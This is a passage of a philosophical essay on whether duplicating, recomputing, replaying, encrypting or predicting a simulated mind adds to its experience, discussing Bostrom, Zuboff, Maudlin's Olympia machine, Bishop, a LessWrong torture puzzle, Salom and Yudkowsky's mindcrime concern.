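A better answer is that infinity causes trouble for Duplication too. If every pain already occurs infinitely many times, the total amount of pain is infinite, and burning a hand leaves it infinite. Anyone who judges acts by the total will find that nobody can make the world worse. But on Duplication the burn is still a further pain that would not have existed otherwise, so a defender can tell people to consider the pains they add instead of the infinite total. A defender of Unification can't give this reply, because on that view the burn adds no pain.

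A defender of Unification might say instead that an act can make an experience occur in more places, and that this is bad when the experience is painful. That would restore ordinary morality, but it would also imply that running Alice's −10 life on a second machine is bad. Unification would then have the same practical implications as Duplication.

### Measuring the background radiation

Bostrom had already argued in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* that a universe containing every possible observation raises a problem about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe, some deceived or unlucky observers will measure 3.1 kelvin even if the true figure is 2.7. Since somebody makes each observation whatever the true temperature is, it is not obvious why our own reading should count as evidence of it.

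His solution is to compare how often each reading occurs. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that one observer in a million gets a false reading, and that anyone may treat her own observation as if it had come at random from all of them. Let $T$ be the true temperature. The evidence from a reading of 2.7 then has the strength

$$\frac{P(\text{reading } 2.7 \mid T = 2.7)}{P(\text{reading } 2.7 \mid T = 3.1)} = \frac{0.999999}{0.000001} = 999{,}999.$$

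An astronomer who began with even odds between the two temperatures should now be almost certain of 2.7.

If Unification is true, however, the many observers in the same state have one experience between them. Let there be $M$ fully detailed ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7, and equally many for 3.1. In a universe that contains all of them, each exists exactly once, whichever temperature is correct. The ratio becomes

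$$\frac{M/2M}{M/2M} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1,$$

and the astronomer is left with even odds. It doesn't help if the numbers are unequal. With three times as many ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7, the share would be three quarters at either temperature, and the ratio would still be 1.

The natural reply for a defender of Unification is to base beliefs on the number of places where an experience occurs, which recovers the figure of 999,999. If a shop has 999 copies of one novel and one copy of another, it stocks two novels, but a customer who picks a book with her eyes shut should expect the first. The defender then has to explain why occurrences matter for belief but not for pain. She might say that the astronomer is asking which observer she is, while the moral question is what there is to feel. That position is coherent, which makes this argument the weakest of Bostrom's three, although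 he would call the reply less natural than saying that there are more experiences of one kind.

Zuboff ran into a similar problem. If everyone is the same subject, as he concludes, the sleeper who wakes in the hotel can no longer infer that the organisers woke everyone, because she would have woken either way. He advises her to act as if they had, since this would increase the amount of experience of being right. The advice makes sense in the hotel, where different sleepers have different experiences. But in a universe that already contains every reading, being right about 2.7 produces more experience than being wrong only if duplicate experiences count separately.

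Bostrom also appeals to direct intuition. If Unification were true, he writes, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never existed anywhere before, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence that some distant brain has already been through. This is unfair to Zuboff, who holds that a duplicated brain still has experience, just as the second copy of a novel still has words in it. The brain has the experience fully at 10:34, but this is not an additional experience. This reply does not address Bostrom's related worry that we could not know whether pricking a finger adds any pain to the world.

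### Splitting a computer down the middle

If copying a brain creates a second experience, that experience should appear at some point in the process. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines a closed simulation like Alice's running on a computer made of copper wires. He turns this computer into two by treating each wire as follows.

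1. A signal passes along the wire while the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and carries the two halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each has the original current and voltage.

Once the memory and the logic gates (the small circuits that do the basic operations) are split in the same way, two computers are running the program. There was one experience at the start and, given Duplication, there are two at the end. Imagining a plane cannot have any effect, and moving the halves apart only adds distance between circuits that already work independently, so Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in.

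This answer is surprising because the insulation does not alter the current, which was not crossing the plane anyway. But before step 3, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half, whereas afterwards the upper half would fail alone. The halves can now respond separately to different inputs, and Bostrom thinks that the number of minds depends on something like this capacity. He adds that Colin Klein's account of what it takes to run a program, which appeals to the dispositions of the parts, gives the same result.

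On this view, an operator who insulates the wires turns Alice's −10 into −20, even though every electron moves as it would have without the insulation. Someone who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens in a system will reject this and need another way to decide when one computer becomes two.

Bostrom then considers carrying out step 3 gradually, with the engineer insulating one component at a time. At first every logic gate has a twin, but each pair's outputs join before reaching the next pair. The machine still runs a single program, and one gate is far too simple to have an experience. As the insulated stretches get longer, a large enough part of the program eventually runs twice for long enough to duplicate part of the experience. Bostrom counts that part as duplicated if the added circuit would have produced an experience on its own. The engineer might, for example,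 have doubled only one minute of Alice's headache.

### A fraction of an experience

The engineer could also insulate all the components at once, with a sheet so thin that signals can leak through it. Let $P$ be the chance that a given signal leaks. There is one computer if $P = 1$ and two if $P = 0$. In between, signals will usually leak often enough to keep the halves working as one machine, but the halves might stay separate by luck. With $P = 0.5$ and only 1,000 occasions for a leak, the chance of no leak is $0.5^{1000}$, or about one in $10^{301}$. Bostrom asks whether such a run would contain two experiences.

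One might say yes, since no signal crossed. But it is also plausible that a system must be somewhat reliable to carry out a computation, and that a sequence of lucky accidents only imitates one. Reliability comes in degrees, so if the second experience depends on it, that experience's existence seems to come in degrees too, and there might be 1.78 experiences of exactly the same kind.

Bostrom argues that this is no reason to reject Duplication, because the same problem arises with only one computer. Suppose a computer's gates each give the right output 99% of the time, and that this is a basic fact about them, with no hidden mechanism that works perfectly until something disables it. The probability that a million operations would all come out right is $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000}$, about one in $10^{4365}$. This is still possible, and if it happened, the machine would pass through exactly the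 same states as a reliable computer.

Bostrom considers a series of such lucky runs on less and less reliable hardware. At one end, the gates are perfect and the program runs. At the other, their outputs don't depend on their inputs, so the machine produces the right states by chance and no program runs. It is hard to believe that the whole experience vanishes when the gates' reliability drops just below some exact figure. Nor does it vanish piece by piece, since every part of the program is affected equally. Bostrom infers that the amount of experience decreases gradually, although what remains feels exactly the same. A machine partway along the series might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience.

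Bostrom argues that there can be less pain even if the pain feels just as bad, in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. This gives him an objection to Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. If the quantity of experience fades but the quality does not, the man at the basketball game in Chalmers's example is right that the uniforms look bright red to him. Bostrom says that this undermines one argument that silicon brains can be conscious but does not show that its conclusion is false.

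If Alice's run is worth −10 on reliable hardware, then a run on unreliable chips that happens to go through the same states, but amounts to only 0.85 of an experience, is worth −8.5. Alice would beg for help in the same words, but there would be less of her suffering. Oddly, an operator who had to run the program could spare her some of it by buying cheaper, less reliable chips and hoping for an identical result.

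Another, less radical explanation of the series of cases is that it may be indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man who is losing his hair is bald. That indeterminacy does not make him a fraction of a bald man. Bostrom mentions the possibility of indeterminacy and suggests that we could then adopt fractions as a more precise version of our concept of a mind. But that would be a decision about how to count, and it would not show that the operator has only 85% of the usual reason to refrain.

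### Thick and thin computers

If splitting a wire can double an experience, can making the wire twice as thick do the same? In the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one participant asks whether two identical 100-year simulations of him would be better than one. Another replies that a single simulation could instead run for 100 years on transistors twice the normal size, or for 200 years at half speed. Both options seem similar to having two copies, but intuitively neither is better than having one.

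The difficulty is sharper with a computer two atoms thick that can be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the thick computer counts for as much as the two thin ones combined, then the amount of experience depends on how much material a machine contains, and the operator would have a reason to run Alice's +10 life on the bulkiest hardware available. If the thick computer counts for only as much as one thin one, then peeling the layers apart doubles the value of the experience, and this must happen at some point in the peeling.

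Bostrom's view commits him to the second position. He can say that the number of independent computations affects experience, that bulk does not, and that the insulation is what separates one computation from two. This distinction is principled, but engineers could build machines that are hard to classify. Suppose the two layers run separately, but compare their states once a second and shut down if they disagree. Between checks, the layers can diverge. If they check after every operation, they can't diverge far before shutting down. Bostrom's test seems to give two experiences for rare checks, one for constant checks, and perhaps some fraction in between. This may be right, but a test that needs fractions to handle ordinary error-checking is less attractive than it was for the copper wires.

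Another way to avoid the problem is to weight each experience by how easy it is to locate in a complete description of the world. A computer with two layers offers two equally simple ways of pointing to Alice, so it has twice the weight of a thin one. Splitting it into two thin computers therefore leaves the total weight unchanged. But anyone who takes this view must accept that thicker computers count for more.

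Another point from the forum discussion is that someone who rejects Duplication could still want a second copy in case the first fails. If each machine has an independent 10% chance of failing before Alice's +10 run begins, a single machine gives an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With two machines, the expected value is $2 \times 9 = 18$ on Duplication. On Unification it is $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$, because both machines fail only 1% of the time. So a mild preference for two copies is not evidence that someone believes there are two experiences.

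### Subjects that overlap

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, ask whether there could be 7/8 of a conscious subject, 1.34 subjects, or something indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. They argue that, on many naturalistic views, the processes behind consciousness are too complex for subjects always to come in determinate whole numbers. We can usually count them, but this may be an accident of vertebrate biology. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, discuss doubts about the usual assumption that each animal contains just one conscious individual.

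This supports Bostrom in one respect, because it makes a fractional answer look less like proof of a mistake. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson also allow for cases with no determinate number, fractional or otherwise. If a machine were indeterminate between one Alice and seventeen, each with a life worth −10, its moral value would lie anywhere between −10 and −170, and the operator could not settle the value by examining the machine more closely.

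The transitivity of unity, a principle Schwitzgebel discusses in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024), raises a problem for the half-insulated computer. According to this principle, if experiences A and B belong to one subject at one time, and so do B and C, then so do A and C. Suppose the engineer has doubled the circuits for Alice's headache but not those for her vision. Each headache is experienced together with the one view of her room. If the principle holds, a single Alice has two identical headaches at once, though she would report only one. If it fails, there are two subjects who share their vision. Bostrom's test implies that there is a second headache but not who has it. That might matter to someone who thinks a good life can compensate for the pain in it, because she needs to know whose life contains the second headache.

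Overlap can also greatly increase the number of minds. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* considers the idea that the whole population of China might form one large mind, and asks whether China minus one person would be another mind with its own moral weight. Similarly, Alice's computer minus one unimportant gate might still run her program. With a billion such gates there would be a billion slightly different systems, and if each counted separately, her −10 would become about −10 billion. The insulation test avoids this result by counting the systems as one, because they share nearly all their parts and so cannot run independently of one another.

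### Copies now and runs later

Duplication and Unification give different totals when a life is run twice, whether the runs happen at the same time or years apart. If any second experience counts as much as the first, running Alice's −10 life twice totals −20 under Duplication and −10 under Unification.

| Thesis | Two runs at the same time | One run, then a recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | −20 | −20 |
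| Unification | −10 | −10 |

Bostrom's argument for Duplication concerns separate physical processes, and a recomputation is a separate process from the first run, even on the same machine. Zuboff holds that an experience would be numerically the same whenever it occurred, even a billion years later.

On a compromise view, simultaneous copies share one experience but a later run adds a new one. This fits the feeling that pain now is a new event, whatever happened last year, but it fits badly with special relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. If the operator and her colleague are on different planets, there may be no absolute fact about whether their runs are simultaneous, and so, on this view, no fact about whether Alice's pain occurs once or twice.

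Tiny differences also matter a great deal on Unification. Recomputing Alice's life with the old seed adds no misery, but changing the seed so that she sees a coin land heads instead of tails on the first morning, and has slightly different experiences ever after, adds almost a whole new life of misery. Runs that diverge halfway give a total in between. Suppose the first half of Alice's life is the same in both runs and worth −6, while the second half differs in its details but is worth −4 in each. The shared half counts once on Unification, so the total is $-6 - 4 - 4 = -14$, compared with −20 on Duplication.

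Playing back the first run also raises the question of whether loading stored states produces any experience. If Unification is true, the answer doesn't change the total, because a playback could only produce an experience that already exists. If Duplication is true, the answer could determine whether pressing the button adds another −10.

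## Whether playing back stored states produces experience: arguments since the 1980s

A playback of Alice's −10 life loads the same states that her first run produced. She suffers again if the states alone are enough for an experience, but not if each state must also cause the next, because the playback loads each one from storage. An early version of this problem concerned a brain instead of a computer.

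### A brain scattered across the galaxy

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) begins with a rich young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and make its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. They believe that the pattern of firing determines what he experiences. Then a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

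The friends consider joining the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly too late. One of them suggests giving each half a cartridge that fires its neurons exactly when signals from the other half would have reached them. Each half can then go through its part of the pattern without contact with the other. A man named Cassander objects that nothing in one half now causes anything in the other. His colleagues ask how a neuron could register whether its impulse came from another neuron or from a cartridge. If they attached a mouth, they say, the young man would report the experience as usual.

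Over the next ten centuries, people divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. An attendant named Spoilar then notices that replacing a worn neuron with a similar one has never seemed to matter. One neuron firing repeatedly could therefore replace all the others of its kind. If the order of the firings doesn't matter either, a single firing of one neuron of each kind is enough for every possible experience, and those firings already occur in the attendants' own heads. But then Spoilar's evidence that neurons exist consists of experiences that could occur even if almost none of the world they seem to reveal existed.

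Zuboff's story suggests that at least one of the conditions the scientists dropped matters, though it doesn't establish which. Causal connection is a natural candidate, because with wires one hemisphere's activity would still have depended on the other's, and the cartridges ended that dependence.

In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum proposed a similar thought experiment. Researchers record the firing of every neuron while a person has an experience, then force the same neurons to fire in the same pattern. During the replay, the signals between neurons don't affect when they fire, so the researchers could block those signals too. If firing is all that matters, the experience survives. Anyone who rejects that view has to say at which step the experience ends, even though every neuron fires as before.

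### Maudlin's machine

Maudlin (1989) pointed out in *Computation and Consciousness* that a computationalist can reply to Zuboff. A program determines both what a system does and what it would have done in other circumstances (its counterfactual behavior). In an intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not fired, but with the cartridges in place, B fires regardless. The scattered neurons therefore no longer run the program, and the computationalist can deny that they produce the young man's experience. She can deny that a playback of Alice produces experience for the same reason.

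Maudlin then described a machine that poses a problem for this reply. He asked how little physical activity a machine needs to run a given program. His example is a Turing machine, a simple computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. Suppose running a program $\pi$ on a tape with contents $\tau$ produces a toothache. Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs $\pi$ in the ordinary way. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. He turns Klara into a new machine, Olympia, as follows.

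1. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara's head visits them when the tape contains $\tau$. If the head visits a trough twice, he puts another trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. He replaces Klara with a simple arm that travels from left to right. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied.
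3. He adds a float to each trough and fixes it at the height the water will have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the float as it passes.
4. Beside each trough he places a complete copy of Klara, frozen at the matching step by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects the block to the float.
5. If a float moves, its chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara takes over from there, and another chain stops the arm.

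When the tape contains $\tau$, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays frozen, so only the arm acts. On its own, the arm computes nothing interesting, because it would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. But Olympia as a whole runs $\pi$, because if the tape were different, a copy of Klara would start up at the first trough where the arm would have gone wrong and continue correctly.

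Maudlin uses Olympia to argue that three principles cannot all be true:

- Running the right program on the right tape is enough to produce a toothache.
- A system that performs only a trivial computation cannot have a toothache.
- Whether a system has a toothache during some period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period.

The first principle implies that Olympia has a toothache when it runs on $\tau$. The second implies that the arm alone does not. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so by the third principle either both have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can't give up the first principle and would lose the core of her theory by giving up the second. He says that, for all he knows, pulses of water could produce toothaches as well as neurons do, so his argument does not rely on a feeling that water troughs are the wrong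 material.

A computationalist might keep the principle about physical activity and insist that activity differs whenever the counterfactuals differ. Maudlin answers that if the ball in a pinball machine always takes the same path, removing pins it never touches does not change what happens on that path, although it changes where the ball would have gone after a different push.

Rejecting the principle has consequences that are just as hard to accept. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen Klara so that it touches nothing. The gears would now jam if a block came out, so Olympia could no longer deal with a changed tape. Olympia would therefore no longer be running $\pi$, and the toothache should disappear. Or suppose the chains rust over many runs until one day they are too weak to pull out the blocks. From then on Olympia would feel nothing, though everything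 moves exactly as it did the day before. Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Two recordings of a person's neurons might match perfectly, yet the computationalist would have to allow that she was unconscious the second time because somebody had cut a connection that played no part in either episode.

Bruno Marchal reached a similar result, the movie-graph argument, independently in 1988, according to the mailing-list post *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*.

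### Replies from Barnes, Klein and Hardcastle

Barnes replied to Maudlin in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991). He argues that a system computes something only if its input is an active cause of what it does, and that Olympia fails this test. The water level in a trough has no effect on whether the arm fills or empties it. A full trough does keep in place the float that would otherwise start a copy of Klara, but this small causal role falls well short of determining the arm's next move.

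Barnes's condition also counts against playback, because none of Alice's stored states is an input from which the computer produces the next.

In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it computes as a Turing machine does. He classes it with the O-machines that Alan Turing described, which get some of their answers from an "oracle" without working them out. He distinguishes the two kinds by where someone could intervene in a machine's basic operations. In Klara, interfering with the reading of one trough could affect later steps. Olympia's arm follows a series of movements fixed in advance, so it has no such step to interfere with. A disk of Alice's stored states looks like another oracle, since it supplies every state without working out any of them.

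In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm, which covers every possible input, and an actual computation, which is one course of events. If consciousness depends on the actual computation, a machine need not be able to handle every possible tape. In that case, the frozen copies of Klara contribute nothing to the experience, and jamming their gears with metal or letting their chains rust cannot remove it. Whether Olympia has a toothache depends on the arm, and she presumably has none because the water does not affect the arm.

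These replies preserve something close to computationalism, but they all require more than Maudlin's first principle does. A machine that would do the right thing on every tape must also do it in the right way. Maudlin's own position is similar. He thinks a functionalist who cares about the causes actually at work has a much more plausible view of Olympia than a computationalist has, and he allows that silicon or hydraulic brains could be conscious.

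### Bishop's unused branches

Bishop (2002) raises a different challenge in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers discusses the thesis that the right computational structure suffices for a mind. This thesis needs an account of when a physical object performs a computation, because people can label the states of almost anything as they like. On Chalmers's account, which Egan (2012) quotes, physical states must match the program's states so that each transition in the program corresponds to a causal transition in the object.

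A program might go from state 1 to state 2 if the next input is 0, and to state 7 if it is 1. If the input is 0, the instruction about state 7 is never used, so an engineer could delete it without changing what happens. Once she has deleted every unused instruction, the program is just a fixed sequence of states, such as 1, 2, 5, 3. A clock goes through the same sequence if we label its first four ticks 1, 2, 5 and 3. Bishop argues that, over a limited time, every open system (one exposed to outside influences) goes through the sequence of states that a given program produces on a given input. He concludes that feelings can never be explained functionally.

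The abstract of the conference talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) presents Bishop's argument as a dilemma. If computation requires little or no causal structure, then whether something computes depends too much on the observer. If it requires a lot of causal structure, including branches that never run, then deleting an unused branch could end an experience without changing anything that happens, much like the metal in Klara's gears.

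The dilemma is especially relevant to a closed simulation like Alice's, because her whole life follows one fixed path. The operator could delete every instruction the path never uses, and Alice would scream and beg exactly as before. It's hard to believe that this would relieve her suffering.

Bishop's point about unused branches does not imply that a clock can suffer. Alice's states have billions of parts, and her program uses many of them to work out what each part will do next. A clock that passes through numbered ticks has nothing that corresponds to neuron A making neuron B fire. Deleting unused branches can leave all of these connections in place, but replacing Alice with a clock removes them. Someone who thinks experience depends on which parts actually act on which can therefore accept Bishop's point and still deny that a clock can suffer.

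This causal view differs from the view that counterfactuals matter, although the two usually agree. Suppose the operator recomputes Alice's life with a checker connected that compares each new state with the stored record and would overwrite any state that differed. The program is deterministic, so no state ever differs. But while the checker is on, changing $s_1$ would not alter the rest of Alice's life, because the checker would undo the change at once. If Alice's agony depends on the counterfactuals, the operator can end it by switching on a device that never alters anything. On the causal view, the checker doesn't affect her agony, which seems right.

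On the causal view, a playback doesn't qualify because its states don't cause one another. Loading a state from disk is also a causal process, but it links each state to its stored record rather than to the state before it. One record produces Alice's pain state and another produces her scream, so the pain state does not cause the scream.

### Five ways to torture John Smith

In *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user asr describes five scenarios that lead from an obvious wrong to something that looks harmless:

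- Someone takes John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind to their earlier condition, as though nothing had happened.
- Someone scans his brain and runs a detailed simulation of its being tortured for ten seconds, over and over.
- Someone stores every step of that simulation on disk and then loads the steps into memory in order, each overwriting the last.
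- The playback is the same, but someone has encrypted each step with a standard cipher such as AES and has lost the key. The key is much shorter than the data, and only one valid decryption is possible.
- The playback is the same again, but the encryption is a one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the data.

The post describes a series of scenarios in which each step seems too small to matter. It starts from the view that there is no moral reason to treat a simulated brain differently from one made of neurons. Playing back the simulation produces the same sequence of states and the same outputs. Encryption changes only the format of the data, and a one-time pad is a kind of encryption. But the last scenario amounts to writing random bytes into memory, which cannot wrong anyone. So either torturing John Smith was harmless, or two scenarios that seem equivalent differ morally.

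The author adds a rough estimate to show that the playback isn't physically absurd. With 120 trillion synapses, one byte for each and one step per millisecond, the recording takes 120 terabytes per step, or 120 petabytes per second. Ten seconds would need 1,200 petabytes. Another participant doubts that one byte is enough for a synapse, but a larger figure wouldn't change the puzzle.

One response is that the original torture is not wrong, because it has no lasting effects. One participant argues that it has the same consequences as the torturer forging a memory of having done it. But this leaves out the ten seconds of pain. As the author replies, it is wrong to abuse a dying person even though he will soon be dead.

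A biological naturalist would draw the line between the man and the simulation. On this view, a computer would feel nothing in any of the other scenarios, so nothing in Alice's program matters for her sake, including her first run. Anyone who thinks Alice could be conscious has to draw the line elsewhere.

### Calculating a state or looking it up

Most participants who suggest a line put it between the simulation and the playback. On their view, John Smith suffers while the computer calculates his states, and copying the results afterwards adds no suffering. The playback seems sinister partly because somebody must have run the simulation to make the recording. One participant adds that if a cosmic ray flips a bit during a playback, it spoils one step, but during a simulation the error can affect everything that follows.

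The post's author objects that calculating and loading can be hard to separate. At every step, the computer might choose at random whether to calculate the next state or load a stored copy. The internal states would be the same either way, and nobody outside could tell which it had done. A moral distinction between the two would then depend on a choice with no visible consequences.

But a fact can matter even when nobody outside can detect it. For example, a paralysed patient who wakes up during an operation may look asleep. Another participant compares the random choice to Russian roulette. The operator creates a risk of torture, and her not knowing the result doesn't make the risk acceptable.

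The gradual transition is harder for the causal view to deal with. Suppose that a moment of pain takes 100 steps, and that the computer calculates each step with probability $q$ and otherwise loads it. The chance that it calculates all of them is $q^{100}$, which is about 37% for $q = 0.99$ and about one in $10^{30}$ for $q = 0.5$. It seems too strict to say that a single loaded step eliminates the whole moment of pain. But if one loaded step makes no difference and a hundred eliminate the pain, there may be no exact number at which it ends. The causal view then has to allow either degrees of experience or cases with no definite answer, as with Bostrom's unreliable computers.

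Lookup tables, which list the answer for every possible input so that a computer only has to find the right entry, produce a similar series of cases. One participant imagines discovering a gigantic table in space that gives the final state of any brain after any period of torture. Pointing a telescope at John Smith's entry would not seem to hurt him. In the next case, separate tables for the regions of his brain replace the single table, and someone must combine their results at short intervals. Later cases use tables for groups of neurons, then for single neurons, and finally for a logic gate with two inputs. The gate's table has only four entries, and using it billions of times is ordinary computing.

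The participant who proposes this series suspects that a table for the whole brain would involve an experience at most once, when it was made, and none when it was used. Tables for single neurons would probably involve some experience each time they were used. This fits the causal view, because what one neuron does still affects which entry the computer looks up for the next, whereas no part of the brain acts on any other during a lookup in a whole-brain table. The participant worries that an AI running uploaded people with as little computation as possible might store more and more of their states for reuse, until their lives consisted mostly of lookups, and that this might be worth less than simulating them in full.

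### Losing the key

If a playback produces no experience, encrypting it makes no difference. Someone who thinks the sequence of states is enough for experience still has to decide whether losing a key can end John Smith's pain. Several participants say that the mind lies in the data and the key together, so that deleting either deletes the mind. But on that view, if the key were on a slip of paper in another country, burning the paper would relieve John Smith without affecting the computer. The unencrypted playback also needs a kind of key, because someone has to know which byte stands for which synapse. If people forgot the file format, the recording would be almost as unreadable as an encrypted one.

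One might instead draw the line at the one-time pad, since it differs mathematically from the ordinary cipher. Let the key have $k$ bits, and let $f$ be the share of strings of the right length that describe a coherent brain state. If a wrong key turns the data into a random-looking string, the expected number of wrong keys that happen to produce a coherent brain state is

$$(2^k - 1)f.$$

A description of a brain contains so many regularities that $f$, the fraction of possible decryptions that describe a brain, must be tiny. Even if $f$ were as high as $2^{-1000}$, the expected number of wrong 256-bit keys that produce such a description would be about $2^{-744}$, which is practically zero. The right key is therefore almost certainly the only one that produces a description of a brain, and that brain is in pain.

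A one-time pad instead compares each bit of data with a bit of the key and writes 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If 1011 stands for pain and the key is 0110, the encrypted string is 1101. But decrypting that string with the key 1001 gives 0100, which could stand for delight. Every string of the same length can be produced by some key, so without the key the encrypted data are no more a record of John Smith in agony than of him on holiday.

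This explains why the last scenario seems innocent, but it doesn't show that the one before it is torture. Another participant points out that lengthening the key leads from one to the other by degrees. Anyone who draws the line here must say that the pain fades as the number of keys that would turn the data into other mental states grows, even though the lost key has no effect on the machine. No feasible test could tell the two kinds of encrypted data apart, either. The waterfall argument extends the problem beyond computers, because a waterfall's motion could stand for any brain state under a suitable interpretation. If a sequence of states is enough for experience and any interpretation counts, then waterfalls contain a great deal of suffering.

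Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so a simulation can be unreadable without being a playback. Someone could encrypt John Smith's starting state in this way, throw away the key, and run the simulation of his torture. Nobody could read the states, but the computer would calculate each one from the last. One participant who sees no torture in the playbacks is uncertain about this case. Another compares throwing away the key to sending a spaceship beyond the edge of the observable universe, where people could still suffer although nobody here could ever see them. It seems right that suffering doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the states. It is less clear that the encrypted calculation preserves the causal connections between John Smith's neurons, since the scheme may mix up the information about them.

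### The Repetition theorem

The physicist Igor Salom makes an argument that would remove the distinction between playback and recomputation. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), he assumes that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness and derives a series of what he calls theorems, though he admits they are not proofs in the mathematical sense. According to his Repetition theorem, if a physical system that gives rise to consciousness repeats exactly the same process, from the same starting state and with the same stimuli, the same experience arises again, and the fact that something similar happened earlier can't prevent it.

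This is plausible for recomputations, so the operator cannot excuse running Alice's −10 life again by saying that the machine has already done the calculation. A defender of Unification could still accept the theorem and say that Alice's one experience now also occurs at another time, but that the amount of experience has not increased.

Salom then asks the reader to imagine a simulation of a conscious android running on a wooden Turing machine, which writes X and O symbols in the sand of a huge beach. The machine writes each new state in a row below the last and erases nothing, so the beach fills with a record of the android's life. At some point a door slams on the android's finger. Further down the beach, another wooden head writes the same rows again, but it copies each one from the earlier record instead of calculating it. Salom claims that if calculating the rows can produce pain, copying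 them can too, because the sand moves in exactly the same way. He concludes that, if classical physics is the whole story, a brain has no greater power to produce experience than the act of writing down a very long number. He thinks we should doubt that classical physics is enough rather than accept this conclusion.

The argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to copying. The sand in the new rows moves the same way, but for different causes. If someone changed a symbol in one of the new rows, the calculating head could produce a different life from there on, while the copying head would go on reproducing the old one. Salom tries to justify the move with a series of hybrid heads, each a little closer to a copier, and finds no objective feature that could explain why experience should stop at any of them. But the causal connections between rows are an objective feature, and the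 hybrids would show only that these connections can disappear gradually.

Another of his cases is harder for the causal view to explain. Suppose someone puts the calculating head back at the first row without smoothing out the old symbols. The head goes through all its operations again, but every symbol it would write is already there, so the sand doesn't move. The first run produced the rows, so nothing seems to produce the android's states a second time. Yet if someone had smoothed the sand first, this would have been an ordinary recomputation, and it would be odd if smoothing sand could determine whether an android is in pain. Defenders of the causal view could say that the head's calculation is enough, even when its result changes nothing. They would then have to explain how much of a calculation can go on without producing any new states before it becomes mere reading.

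Even so, the causal view handles these cases better than its rivals. If the sequence of states is enough for experience, it is hard to exclude encrypted recordings and waterfalls, while if counterfactuals are needed, idle pieces of metal can switch pain off. Requiring biology avoids both problems but implies that Alice was never conscious. The table shows whether Alice has an experience in each case, assuming her program has everything else the view requires. A second experience would add another −10 if Duplication is true and experiences count equally.

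| View | First run | Recomputation | Playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of states suffices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual structure is needed | Yes | Yes, unless a checker would undo any change | No, unless idle machinery would take over after a change |
| Causal production is needed | Yes | Yes, with or without a checker | No, with or without idle machinery |
| Biology is needed | No | No | No |

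## Whether predicting a mind in detail already creates it: the debate from 2008

Unlike a playback, a prediction is supposed to come before the experience. But if the operator works out every state of Alice's −10 life before deciding whether to start it, the operator may already be doing the same calculation as an ordinary run. Anyone who thinks a run can make Alice suffer should think this calculation can too, even if the operator calls it a prediction.

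### Models that may be people

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how someone might create a person this way by accident. He draws an analogy with astronomy, where early models of the planets, with their cycles and epicycles, looked little like the real solar system. Later models followed simplified planets from moment to moment, and let astronomers deduce Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An AI trying to predict the people around it as well as possible might likewise end up with models that work much as people do. Such a model could be a person without being the person it was modeled on. If the AI asked an accurate model of Yudkowsky whether he was conscious, the model would answer that he seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky would.

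Arbital's *Mindcrime* introduces the problem by comparing models of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer's model must simulate how air flows over the wings. Models of people can also vary in detail. If an AI suspects that a man called Fred is unhappy, it may test thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him. Each version might suffer while its model runs, and would cease to exist when the AI discarded that hypothesis.

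Yudkowsky questions whether leaving many details abstract keeps a predictive model from being conscious. The abstract parts still have a place in the calculation, and the system they belong to may be sentient. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that accurate models are usually people, since some methods of predicting what a person will say may have little in common with how she comes to say it. An operator who predicts Alice in detail can't argue that the model is too abstract to be conscious, because such a prediction, by definition, leaves nothing out.

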